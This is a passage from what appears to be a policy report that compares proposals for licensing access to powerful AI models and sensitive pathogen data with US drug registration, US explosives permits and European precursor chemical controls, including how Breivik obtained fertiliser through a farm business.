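Some critics of government involvement worry more about who would be in charge than about capacity. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that recent US actions are moving the question of access "from open politics into the narrower register of national security". Carter and Butchello's interviewee expressed a similar concern about intimidation. Feldman and colleagues require neither public criteria nor a way for refused researchers to appeal outside the agency, and their option would be easier to defend with both.

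### A public board for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues pay much more attention to fair procedure, although they would restrict the training data for biological models rather than the use of the models. They chose data because two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when developers left viral data out of training. Evo 2 then improved at such tasks after further training on viruses that infect humans. If a dangerous ability depends on scarce data, controlling the data may work even when developers release their models openly.

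The Biosecurity Data Level proposal has five levels and covers only newly created data. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would include general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, with managed access and logs of who used it. At level 2, users would need accredited identities. Level 3 would cover properties such as how easily a virus spreads, for virus families likely to infect humans, and somebody would have to approve each use. Level 4 would cover data on variants with enhanced properties from virus families likely to cause pandemics, and users would have to pass screening in advance. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their code in a secure facility that checks what they take out.

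Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own planned data first, and an institutional or regional committee would review the result by a guaranteed deadline. The Board, or a part of it, would itself review the more concerning types of experiment, so government control would be strongest there. Researchers would have a guaranteed response time for access requests and could appeal government decisions to a neutral arbiter. The rules would bind all scientists, including those without government grants.

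These protections respond to problems with how the government already controls access to data. When scientists ask the NIH for human genetic data, its access committees can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want an arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. They also want Congress to pay for a secure computing platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

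Of the proposals for vetting researchers, this one comes closest to equal treatment because it combines clear rules with deadlines and appeals. Some suggested security measures could still disadvantage newcomers. One at level 3 identifies users by how they type and move the cursor, which requires months of data on each person. The Board's powers would cover data, so its approval would not help a researcher whom an AI company had refused.

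*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia blogger, tests the idea against the events of January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before anyone knew it would cause a pandemic. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results. The blogger thinks much of this work could have fallen under level 3 or 4. Even the genome might have fallen under level 1 in Bloomfield and colleagues' version.

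Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. The blogger replies that a panel would have had to recognise the outbreak as serious before the evidence was clear, perhaps before the panel had met. A rule could instead lift restrictions automatically when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of disease, and let the panel restore them later. That would speed up research, but nobody could take back the data released in the meantime.

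### A licence for ordinary users

The AI driver's licence, with its online course and test, would affect far more people. The proposal would require it for any system in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. This is an odd way to prevent misuse, because the Act assigns systems to that category largely by what people use them for, such as healthcare or law enforcement. A nurse using a diagnostic tool might therefore need a licence when someone asking a general model for exploits would not.

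For now, the proposal rejects background checks, which Switzerland requires for firearm licences, because of the cost, the delay and likely public resistance. It favours a single permanent licence over separate classes for different models, but would require new training if new models changed the risks. Licensing everyone who passes the test treats applicants more equally than any scheme in which somebody judges their character or career. The licence would not stop a capable criminal, but it might help investigators after a crime by giving them a list of people with access to advanced systems.

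Providers would no longer decide which systems needed a licence, who was eligible for one or which applicants qualified, but they could still refuse access to people who had one.

One reader of the proposal predicted that committees and pressure groups would fill the test with arbitrary rules, and that the licence would block business competition more than it promoted safety. The reader also objected to giving China and Russia a say, through an international body, in what software people may use. The authors accept that the licence could strengthen monopolies and that users might switch to providers abroad. They see one helpful precedent in China, where companies already have to check users' real names and could check a licence at the same time.

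### Bills in Congress

The main US bills of 2026 on powerful AI would regulate developers and their models. The Obernolte-Trahan bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), is typical. Licensed verifiers would check that large developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The bill therefore addresses dangerous users, but as a risk for developers to manage.

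Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes two July bills with a similar focus. One would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, and the other would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing of AI systems and ban the most dangerous ones.

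The Ban Superintelligence Act would require AI laboratories to get a federal permit. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide who may work on "advanced" AI, and its head could change the definition as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. A security researcher who wanted to use a finished model would not need the permit, and the permit would not give them a right to access the model.

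The *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that went from committee to the full chamber in May. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* explains that people would have to prove their age before using almost any AI system that answers open-ended questions, and that ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough. Congress would decide who is eligible, and companies would check each user. Because the test is age, it would not distinguish an adult who wants to patch a hospital's software from one who wants to attack it.

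## Controlled-substance registration in the United States

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, doctors, pharmacies, laboratories and drug companies in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency in the Department of Justice, before they handle any drug on an official list. More than 2.2 million people and businesses are registered. Registration works as a licence, because handling the drugs without it is a crime and the DEA can refuse applicants. Applicants refused by the DEA have much stronger rights than people refused by an AI company. However, registration doesn't guarantee access to the drugs, since private businesses may still decline to supply them.

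### Schedules and the public interest

The Act sorts drugs into five groups called schedules. LegiPlex's *US Federal 2025-2026 Regular Session*, a digest of bills, describes a Schedule I drug as one with a high potential for abuse and no currently accepted medical value. Heroin and LSD are in Schedule I. Doctors can prescribe drugs in the other four schedules, which range from oxycodone in Schedule II to cough medicines with a little codeine in Schedule V. The DEA can add a drug to a schedule without changing the rules on who may register. It took 21 scheduling actions in 2025, according to the Department of Justice's 2027 budget request for the agency.

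Everyone in the supply chain, from the importer to the pharmacy, has to register, but patients do not. The government vets about two million professionals and businesses and leaves them to assess tens of millions of patients.

The legal test for registration depends on what the applicant wants to do. The table summarises the tests in section 823 of Title 21 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *§823 Registration Requirements* reproduces. The statute gives the decision on whether to register an applicant to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the DEA.

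| Applicant | When the DEA must register the applicant |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs | Only if it finds that registration is consistent with the public interest and US treaty obligations |
| Distributor | Unless it finds that registration is inconsistent with the public interest |
| Physician, pharmacy or other practitioner, Schedules II to V | If state law authorises the applicant, unless registration is inconsistent with the public interest |
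| Researcher, Schedule I | If the health secretary finds the researcher qualified and the project sound, unless a ground for revoking a registration applies |

A company that wants to make heroin for research must show the DEA that registering it is in the public interest, whereas the DEA must register a licensed physician unless it finds that doing so would be against the public interest. For practitioners, the DEA considers five factors: the state licensing board's recommendation, experience with controlled drugs, drug-related convictions, compliance with drug laws, and other conduct that "may threaten the public health and safety". Officials can check the first four against records, but the fifth requires judgment, so a physician's registration is close to a fixed-criteria licence with some discretion.

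### A physician's application

The state medical board does most of the screening, because a physician needs a state licence before the DEA will consider an application. *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), describes the DEA application. The physician fills in an online form, pays $888 for a three-year registration and answers questions about any criminal record or professional discipline. The physician also ticks a box to confirm the required training in treating addiction, usually eight hours, but the DEA does not ask for a certificate.

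One of 81 specialists then confirms the state licence, looks for disciplinary action, checks the applicant's Social Security number and searches one DEA database and two commercial ones. If the specialist finds anything worrying, they must refer the case to an investigator. Otherwise they approve the application, generally without a supervisor's review.

This process supports equal treatment. Two physicians with valid state licences and clean records should get the same answer, whether they work at a famous hospital or alone in a small town. The DEA also gains little from approving any one applicant, because it sets registrants' fees to cover the full cost of the programme. Those fees came to over $1.8 billion in three years. However, a physician who loses a state licence through a state board's mistake can lose the federal registration as well.

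Renewal is even easier. Between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years, the DEA received about 2.1 million applications, and its computer system approved roughly 1.5 million renewals without anyone reviewing them. The DEA objected to the term "auto-approved", which the auditors said came from the agency's own documents. Specialists handled the remaining applications, about 672,000. At the current staffing level, that is about eleven per specialist every working day, on top of training and public inquiries. Nearly a fifth of specialist posts were vacant in July 2025.

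Even so, the register seems fairly accurate about who holds a licence. The auditors checked 300 practitioners in ten states and found that 297 had active state licences. Eight had arrests and periods of medical probation on their state records, and the DEA had referred only two of them for further review. It later examined the other six and found no misconduct involving controlled drugs. The auditors did not draw a random sample, so the result may not hold for all registrants. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared 1.4 million registrants with other records. It found 864 who were potentially ineligible or posed a higher risk, including some listed in official records as dead or in prison.

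A registered physician may need further permission for some kinds of prescribing. DEA (2026) announced a special registration for prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine. *DEA final rule creates long-awaited special registration for telemedicine prescribing* (Landi, 2026) explains that qualified clinicians will be able to prescribe without first seeing the patient in person, subject to extra record-keeping and monitoring. The DEA took eighteen years to create this registration after Congress provided for it in 2008, whereas AI companies have revised their access rules within weeks.

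### A researcher who wants a Schedule I drug

Suppose a university chemist wants to study a compound related to fentanyl, hoping to find a better overdose treatment. Under the ordinary procedure, the DEA sends the chemist's application for registration to the health secretary, whose department judges the chemist's competence and the merits of the research plan. The department also consults the DEA on how to prevent theft or diversion, meaning the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. If the department finds the chemist qualified, the DEA may refuse only on a ground that would also justify revoking an existing registration.

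The law gives the DEA fairly narrow grounds to refuse a registration, but the procedure has been slow and cumbersome. As of 2019, researchers waited 105 days on average for a registration, according to *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment*, a report by BrainFutures, a non-profit that campaigns for easier research. The report adds that scientists needed separate registrations for each site and each member of staff, and further approval to make even small amounts of a drug, and that some abandoned their projects.

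The HALT Fentanyl Act (2025) permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I but also made them easier to study. It created a faster route for research conducted or funded by the federal departments of health, defence or veterans affairs, and for research on drugs that already have federal clearance for human trials. The researcher sends the DEA a notice with the name and quantity of the drug, the grant or trial number, and proof of permission under state law. The DEA does not review the research plan. A researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can start work 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or begin formal proceedings to refuse one.

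The new route favours scientists with federal money. A grant number is quick to check, and the funder has usually assessed the project already, so there is a reasonable case for relying on that assessment. But a chemist with a private grant and no approved trial must still use the ordinary procedure, even if the project is just as safe. Proposals for vetting AI users have a similar bias towards established institutions.

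Registered researchers can now let colleagues at the same institution work under their registration. They must give the DEA each colleague's name and accept responsibility for that person's actions with the drug as if they were their own. The DEA then has 30 days to object. This should save a large laboratory a lot of paperwork, but a cautious professor may hesitate to risk their own registration for a newcomer. The Act also lets one registration cover several sites if the same institution controls them all and they are in the same city or county.

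A drug can enter Schedule I while scientists are studying it. *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026), published in August by the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy, warned that this could obstruct research on SR-17018, a compound from publicly funded work on safer painkillers. The HALT Fentanyl Act partly addresses this concern by letting scientists who already hold a Schedule I research registration continue their work if they apply to add the new drug within 90 days. A copy of the application is enough to show a manufacturer that it may lawfully supply them. Scientists without such a registration have no right to continue while they apply for one.

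The Act required the DEA to issue rules by January 2026, but by 9 February the agency had published neither rules nor guidance, according to BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026). Researchers had a legal right to use the faster route by sending a notice, but did not know where or how to send it. The rules are also missing from the DEA's list of notices from June to early December 2026, but that list may be incomplete because it omits the telemedicine rule too.

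### Refusal and revocation

Before the DEA can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration, it must serve an order to show cause, which explains its reasons and gives the applicant or registrant a chance to respond. DEA's *Administrative Actions* lists five grounds for revocation: a materially false application, a drug-related felony conviction, loss of state authority, an act that makes registration inconsistent with the public interest, and exclusion from Medicare or a state health programme. The applicant or registrant may propose a plan to correct the problem, which the agency must consider.

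The next stage is a hearing, which follows the ordinary federal rules for formal agency proceedings and is separate from any criminal case, according to the text of section 824 on CustomsMobile. An administrative law judge at the agency makes a recommendation and the DEA's Administrator decides, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) explained. The losing party can then appeal to a federal appeals court. A refused applicant therefore gets reasons, a hearing and eventually a decision-maker outside the agency, none of which the AI companies promise on their programme pages.

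The DEA can suspend a registration before any hearing if it finds that the registrant's failure to meet its legal obligations creates a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. A similar rule would suit AI, where misuse can do harm within hours, but only if the hearing follows quickly.

The DEA rarely takes formal action against registrants. In the 2025 fiscal year it began a record 176 actions (135 orders to show cause and 41 immediate suspensions), or about one for every 12,500 registrants. Its list of notices from 8 June to 2 December 2026 contains 52 final decisions on named practitioners, pharmacies and other businesses, including one decision that the agency later rescinded. The titles do not distinguish refusals from revocations. Applicants who withdraw when an investigator starts asking questions never receive a decision, so the system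 probably turns away more people than these counts show.

These rights take a long time to exercise. The DEA refused to register Hil Rizvi, a Utah physician, because of false answers in a June 2024 application, and the refusal took effect in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Orders Action Against Physician Hil Rizvi's Practice* (2025). The agency suspended a Colorado nurse practitioner in February 2025, and the Administrator signed the final revocation in October, more than seven months later, according to DEA's *Dawn Evert, N.P.; Decision and Order* (2025). Even a practitioner who eventually won would have been unable to prescribe controlled drugs during such a wait.

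The DEA also uses revocation to deter other registrants. It gave deterrence as one reason for revoking a Texas pharmacy's registration, effective December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Pharmacy Place LLC Under DEA Scrutiny*.

Applicants who do not fit the usual categories may need a lawyer and may wait a long time. Law360's *After Litigation, Ayahuasca Church Gets DEA Registration* reports that an Iowa church reached an agreement with the DEA to use ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, in its worship only after years of litigation.

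### Pharmacists and distributors as gatekeepers

Employers, insurers and others who are not registered themselves can pay $20 a year to search a DEA database of registrants' names and status, according to a Federal Register notice. The credential system works, but it only shows a seller that a sale would be lawful. The registration statute does not oblige pharmacies to fill prescriptions or distributors to supply pharmacies, and DEA rules give both of them reasons to refuse.

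One DEA regulation makes doctors responsible for prescribing properly and places a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills the prescription. Pharmacists break the law if they knowingly fill a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose, even if a registered doctor wrote it. They look for warning signs, such as a patient who pays cash or has travelled a long way, but a cancer patient who sees a distant specialist may show the same signs. Refusing is usually safer for pharmacists, because they can lose their livelihood for filling a bad prescription but seldom face a penalty for turning away a patient in pain.

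Distributors have a similar duty to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern. Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio distributor, had software that held unusual orders for review, but its staff released many of them without resolving the doubts and reported few. The DEA revoked the company's registration in 2015.

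A federal appeals court upheld the revocation in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017). The court accepted the DEA's view that a distributor that has reported a suspicious order must either refuse to ship it or investigate and determine that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market. The DEA continues to act against distributors. Its news release page, *Pharmaceuticals/Pharmacists/Physicians*, includes the immediate suspension of Richie Pharmacal, a distributor in Kentucky. To keep its own registration, a distributor has to judge customers whom the government has already approved.

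Lawsuits over the opioid epidemic made distributors even stricter. In 2022 the three largest, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, finalised a settlement worth up to $21 billion with most US states. They agreed to limit each pharmacy's orders of controlled drugs, pool their data and cut off pharmacies that showed signs of diversion. Distributors often kept the limits secret from pharmacists to make evasion harder. That may well work, but it also prevents honest pharmacies from planning their orders or showing that their limits are too low.

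Registered pharmacies and their patients soon had trouble getting drugs. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that distributors were blocking orders for stimulants that treat attention deficit disorder and for anti-anxiety drugs, as well as opioids. Such reports do not show how many blocked orders were for patients with a real need. A telephone survey by Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) gives firmer evidence about refusals by pharmacies. Of more than 900 pharmacies called in counties with many overdose deaths, about one in five said they would not dispense buprenorphine, a controlled drug that treats opioid addiction. Refusing to supply it may make people less safe, because untreated patients may go back to street drugs.

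The settlement's limits show a risk in designing an AI user licence. If the law lets providers turn away licensed users and also makes them liable for harm those users cause, many will probably refuse anyone who looks unusual. A duty to serve licensed users would need to include some protection for providers that supply them in good faith.

### The research cannabis monopoly

Regulators, as well as private companies, can use the registration system to exclude people. From 1968 the University of Mississippi grew cannabis for researchers under a federal contract, and for about half a century it was the only grower the DEA registered for this purpose. Some scientists complained that its cannabis was weaker and less varied than what patients were using.

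Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied in 2001 to become a second grower. His sponsor was the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, a non-profit that wanted cannabis for clinical trials. In 2007 a DEA administrative law judge recommended approving the application. The agency's acting head refused it in January 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

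Craker applied to manufacture a Schedule I drug, so he faced the statute's most demanding test. The test requires the DEA to consider "limiting" bulk production to a number of firms that can supply enough under "adequately competitive conditions". This is meant to prevent diversion, since fewer growers are easier to watch. The DEA reasoned that Mississippi could meet researchers' needs and that other growers could compete for the federal contract at renewal. The court accepted this reading, even though only one grower could hold the contract at a time.

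The refusal therefore depended largely on whether the country needed another grower, rather than on whether Craker was likely to let cannabis reach the illegal market. He lost after twelve years despite a public statute, a hearing and a favourable recommendation. A "need" test can protect the existing licence holder even when officials have no commercial stake. If AI licences had a similar test, an official could decide that enough security firms already had access to the strongest models.

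The DEA announced in 2016 that it would consider more growers but did not register any until 2021. A 2022 law requires the DEA to approve a complete application to grow cannabis for research, or ask for more information, within 60 days. It has another 30 days to decide once it receives the information, and it must explain any refusal in writing. However, these deadlines apply only when the DEA has announced that it will increase the number of growers. An application does not count as complete until the applicant has been through the ordinary review for manufacturers, where Craker's application spent years.

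In November 2026, more than 900 businesses nationwide, including medical marijuana dispensaries, were moving into a new federal registration system (Rowe, *DEA begins issuing federal registrations to Texas medical marijuana dispensaries*, 2026). A month earlier, a DEA judge had put the rescheduling of marijuana on hold (Psychedelics Today, *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing*, 2026).

### The opioid epidemic

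Nearly a million people in the United States died of drug overdoses between 1999 and 2020. Prescription opioids drove much of the early increase in deaths. Registered companies made and distributed these drugs, registered doctors prescribed them, and registered pharmacies sold them. In one well-known case, which Eric Eyre reported in the Charleston Gazette-Mail in 2016, distributors sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

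Stricter checks on applicants would probably not have prevented the opioid epidemic. Doctors who ran "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone, had needed state licences to register, and many would have had clean records. The main failure was in how the DEA supervised registrants afterwards. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency had responded slowly to the epidemic and had made poor use of its data and its strongest powers, including immediate suspension. The DEA also limits how much of each Schedule I and II drug manufacturers may produce each year. It raised the limit for oxycodone by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, while opioid deaths were rising.

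This record gives little support for leaving access to private companies. Distributors could see how many pills they were sending to Kermit and had a legal duty to report suspicious orders, but they also earned money from each shipment. They became more cautious after lawsuits and enforcement had made shipping expensive. An AI provider that profits from a customer's use faces a similar temptation, although it can see each request, whereas a distributor never sees the patient.

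Registration had little effect on the next phase of the epidemic, in which illegally made fentanyl became the main cause of overdose deaths. Its makers and sellers operate without registering with the DEA, which seized more than 47 million fentanyl pills in 2025. Those deaths can't fairly be blamed on the licensing of doctors, but they show that a licence can achieve much less once people can get a dangerous product elsewhere, as AI users can when an open-weight model has the ability they want.

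The DEA still does little routine monitoring of prescribers. DOJ OIG found that in April 2025 the agency had fewer than 700 investigators for over 1.9 million medical practitioners and did not schedule routine investigations of them. Most investigations of practitioners began with a complaint or a tip. The agency has since added some practitioners to its 2026 schedule, but it did not show the auditors how it decided the number.

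## Licences to buy explosives and their ingredients

US law leaves officials less room for judgment over explosives than over controlled drugs. Anyone who meets a published list of conditions is entitled to a federal permit to buy dynamite, without showing a need for it. European governments also control many ordinary chemicals that people can turn into explosives. They require members of the public to show a need for these chemicals or bar them from buying any, but they exempt businesses. Anders Breivik used a registered farm business to buy fertiliser for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011.

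### Federal permits in the United States

Congress created the present system in 1970. Its stated purpose, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, was to reduce the danger from misuse and unsafe storage without placing "undue or unnecessary" burdens on law-abiding users. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, runs the system. At first, people who bought and used explosives within one state generally needed no federal permit. *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (ATF, 2003) explains that, under the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, everyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit since 24 May 2003.

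The table shows the three kinds of permission and how many of each were active in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Permission | Who needs it | Highest fee the law allows | Longest validity | Number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Manufacturers, importers and dealers | $200 | Three years | 3,359 |
| User permit | Users who want to buy without the limits below | $200 | Three years | 5,576 |
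| Limited permit | Users who take delivery up to six times a year, from sellers in their own state | $50 | One year | 20 |

Congress created the limited permit for small users, such as a farmer who occasionally blasts tree stumps, but hardly anyone holds one. Price may be part of the reason, because at the highest fees a user permit costs only about $17 a year more than a limited permit and has none of its restrictions.

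A small blasting company that wants a user permit must give ATF the names and details of all employees who will handle explosives. It must also send fingerprints and a photograph of each "responsible person", meaning anyone with the power to direct its policies on explosives. An ATF investigator then checks that the company has a secure place to store explosives. The company must have premises in a state, certify that it knows the state and local laws, and not have wilfully broken the explosives law. None of its responsible persons or explosives handlers may be in a category of people the statute disqualifies.

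That list, in another part of the U.S. Code, covers:

- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives
- unlawful drug users and addicts
- people whom a court or similar body has found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- people who have renounced US citizenship
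- most foreign nationals who are not permanent residents.

Dealers also may not sell to anyone under 21.

### How fixed the criteria are

This permit is very close to a fixed-criteria licence. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 843*, the Attorney General "shall issue" the permit if the applicant meets the conditions. The statute does not require officials to consider the applicant's character, the public interest or whether the area already has enough blasting companies. The DEA refused Lyle Craker largely because it saw no need for a second cannabis grower, but officials could not refuse an explosives permit on that ground.

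ATF must approve or refuse an application within 90 days, twice the limit before the 2002 Act. A refused applicant gets the specific grounds in writing and a prompt hearing at a convenient place. The applicant then has 60 days after the hearing decision to take the case to a federal appeals court. An employee who fails the background check also gets the grounds, with instructions for appealing and for seeking relief.

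A fixed list of disqualifications treats applicants alike, but it can be a crude measure of danger. A fraud conviction from college still disqualifies a 60-year-old. Praising bombings online does not by itself disqualify anyone. An indictment does, even though a jury may later acquit the person. Some of the rules reflect political choices as much as evidence of risk. For example, convictions for price-fixing and similar business offences do not disqualify applicants, but refugees generally cannot handle explosives until they become permanent residents.

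Congress made these crude rules more flexible by letting disqualified people ask for relief. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General "may" grant it after considering the person's record and reputation, the danger to public safety and the public interest. Most applicants therefore face fixed rules, and only those who fail them need an official's favourable opinion. The same arrangement would be sensible for an AI user licence, because a biased official could not refuse anyone who met the conditions, although they could still approve someone who did not.

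The relief procedure favours existing permit holders. An indicted permit holder can keep working under the permit until ATF decides on relief, while a new applicant facing the same charge has to wait without one.

### Few refusals and slow clearances

In the 2025 fiscal year ATF carried out 920 inspections of applicants for explosives licences and permits. It approved 723 applications and refused two, and applicants withdrew or abandoned the other 195. These figures exclude any applications that ATF decided without an inspection. Refusals are also rare for firearms licences, with 14 in 8,562 inspections.

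The rules may keep out more people than the low number of refusals suggests. Since the list of disqualifications is public, people with serious convictions have little reason to apply. Others may withdraw when an investigator finds a problem with their storage. ATF does not publish the reasons for withdrawal, so the figures do not show how many of the 195 were dangerous, how many were unprepared and how many changed their plans.

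ATF continues to check holders after it issues a permit. It carried out 3,304 compliance inspections in the same year, equivalent to more than a third of all holders, and found no violations in 83 percent of inspections. Poor stock records were by far the most common problem, and only six inspections ended with a recommendation to revoke a licence or permit. ATF can make more routine checks than the DEA because it oversees fewer than 9,000 explosives licences and permits, although its 722 investigators also inspect the firearms trade.

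Under ATF's rule *Issuance of license or permit*, the 90-day limit starts only when the agency receives a "properly executed" application. ATF acknowledges that old court records and unreadable fingerprints can prevent it from finishing the checks in time. Neither the statute nor the rule automatically gives applicants a permit if ATF misses the deadline.

Employees can wait even longer. The Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), an industry association, complains that ATF processes clearances by hand and can take up to six months. IME also wants workers to be able to take a clearance to a new employer, and long-standing employees to get a timely appeal if a check flags them when their company renews its permit. IME has an interest in describing the worst cases, but its complaint about transfers seems fair. Repeating the whole check adds little when a worker cleared at one quarry moves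 to another a few days later. A public credential for AI users could avoid this repetition by belonging to the individual.

### Chemicals with ordinary uses

The US permit covers finished explosives, but bombers can make their own. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols made the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 largely from ammonium nitrate, a farm fertiliser. Congress passed a law in 2007 to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but had not put them into force more than a decade later.

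European governments have gone further in controlling these ingredients, known as explosives precursors. This is harder than licensing dynamite because many more people have an innocent use for precursors. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) notes that disinfectants, shampoos and nail polish removers contain weak forms of them. The law therefore restricts only products above a set concentration, which is 12 percent for hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach.

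An earlier EU regulation, which applied from September 2014, let each country choose between banning public sales of the stronger products, licensing buyers and registering each sale. By 2018 the Commission had concluded that this mixture of systems created security gaps and made trade across borders harder. Regulation 2019/1148 replaced the earlier regulation in February 2021 and removed the registration option, so each country must now either ban public sales or license buyers. It also prohibits countries from licensing some chemicals. For example, the Council of the European Union reasoned in its draft that the public had no legitimate use for strong potassium chlorate.

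In countries that issue licences, officials must consider the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and any possible substitutes. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the intended use is legitimate. The licence is discretionary, and two careful officials could easily disagree about whether a hobby counts as a need.

Luxembourg has chosen a ban rather than licences, according to *Precursors to explosives*, a guide from its national protection agency, HCPN. A model-aircraft enthusiast there cannot buy fuel with a high concentration of nitromethane, while one in Britain can apply for a licence, even if the two are equally harmless. EU law gives people in different member states the same formal protection from arbitrary decisions by sellers, but their chance of buying still depends on where they live.

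### The British licence

Great Britain has kept licensing since it left the EU. *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* (2023), from the Home Office (the interior ministry), sets out the procedure. An applicant proves their identity and address, gets someone to countersign the application and pays a non-refundable fee of £39.50. The Home Office then checks the applicant's criminal record and health. A licence lasts up to three years and names the chemicals, strengths and amounts that its holder may have. Possessing a listed chemical without a licence can lead to two years in prison.

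Applicants must show a need for the chemicals, and officials pay "particular regard" to the intended use, according to the Home Office's *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants must declare every conviction, including old ones that they could normally leave out. The Home Office automatically refuses anyone who wants a chemical for a purpose that a safer product would serve, such as unblocking a drain. AI licensing could copy this rule, which is fixed and easy to apply. An official could refuse access to an unrestricted model for a task that the ordinary model already does well, without deciding whether the applicant is dangerous.

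Some requirements are harder for foreigners to meet. Applicants who are not British citizens need a certificate of good conduct from the police in their country of citizenship. This is reasonable, because British records will not show a conviction in Brazil. But a refugee may be unable to request one safely, and the published procedure includes no alternative.

A refused applicant can ask for an internal review under *The Control of Poisons and Explosives Precursors Regulations 2015* (2015). Neither the licensing guidance nor the government's memorandum on later changes gives the number of licences granted or refused, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the test of need, let alone whether they treat similar applicants alike. ATF's short annual table is much more useful for judging this.

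The British licence is not valid in Northern Ireland, which issues its own. Someone who moves from Belfast to Liverpool needs a new licence for the same acid.

### The exemption for professionals

Businesses and professionals in Britain and the EU do not need a licence for precursors they use in their work. The exemption is understandable, because farms, laboratories, swimming pools and metalworkers use these chemicals in large amounts, and licensing all of them would be a huge task for a small reduction in risk. But it means that hobbyists buying a litre or two face stricter checks than businesses buying by the tonne.

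Breivik prepared and carried out his attacks before either EU regulation applied, but he exploited the same distinction between professionals and the public that the regulations make.

1. In 2009 he registered a one-man business, Breivik Geofarm, supposedly to grow vegetables. He later wrote that the business was a cover for buying fertiliser.
2. In late 2010 he ordered a small amount of chemicals from an online shop in Poland. Norwegian customs put his name on a list of buyers and sent it to the security service, which did not follow it up in time.
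3. In spring 2011 he rented a farm north of Oslo, which gave him a plausible address and somewhere to work unseen.
4. He ordered about six tonnes of fertiliser from a large agricultural supplier, which delivered it in early May. A spokeswoman later said that the order was normal for a farm of that kind.
5. On 22 July he set off a bomb made from some of the fertiliser outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people. He then shot dead most of the 69 people who died in his attack on a youth camp on the island of Utøya.

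The supplier made no obvious mistake. Its customer was a registered business with a real farm, and the order was of the usual size. Breivik had no serious criminal record, so a background check would probably have cleared him. His front organisation was good enough to pass because the only test was whether he looked like a farmer.

Later rules require more checks on professional customers. EU sellers must record the buyer's identity, business and intended use of the product. Britain introduced similar checks in October 2023. A supplier there must be satisfied that the purchase has a purpose "reasonably connected" with the customer's business, and must keep the record for 18 months, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023). These checks would catch an impostor whose order does not fit the stated business,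 such as a hairdresser who orders fertiliser, but they would probably not have caught Breivik, whose paperwork matched his order. The EU definition of a professional user includes part-time farmers, regardless of how much land they have.

Connecting the two purchases would have been more promising. Neither the Polish order nor the fertiliser meant much by itself, but a new farmer who had bought both might have deserved a visit. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2012 that the security service could have become aware of Breivik earlier with better working methods, but it did not find that the service could and should have stopped him.

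An AI licence that exempted registered companies would have the same weakness. Breivik's business was about two years old when he ordered the fertiliser, so it would have met the one-year minimum that Anthropic sets for small security-testing firms. Anthropic's other requirements for those firms are harder to fake, but a patient attacker could hire certified testers.

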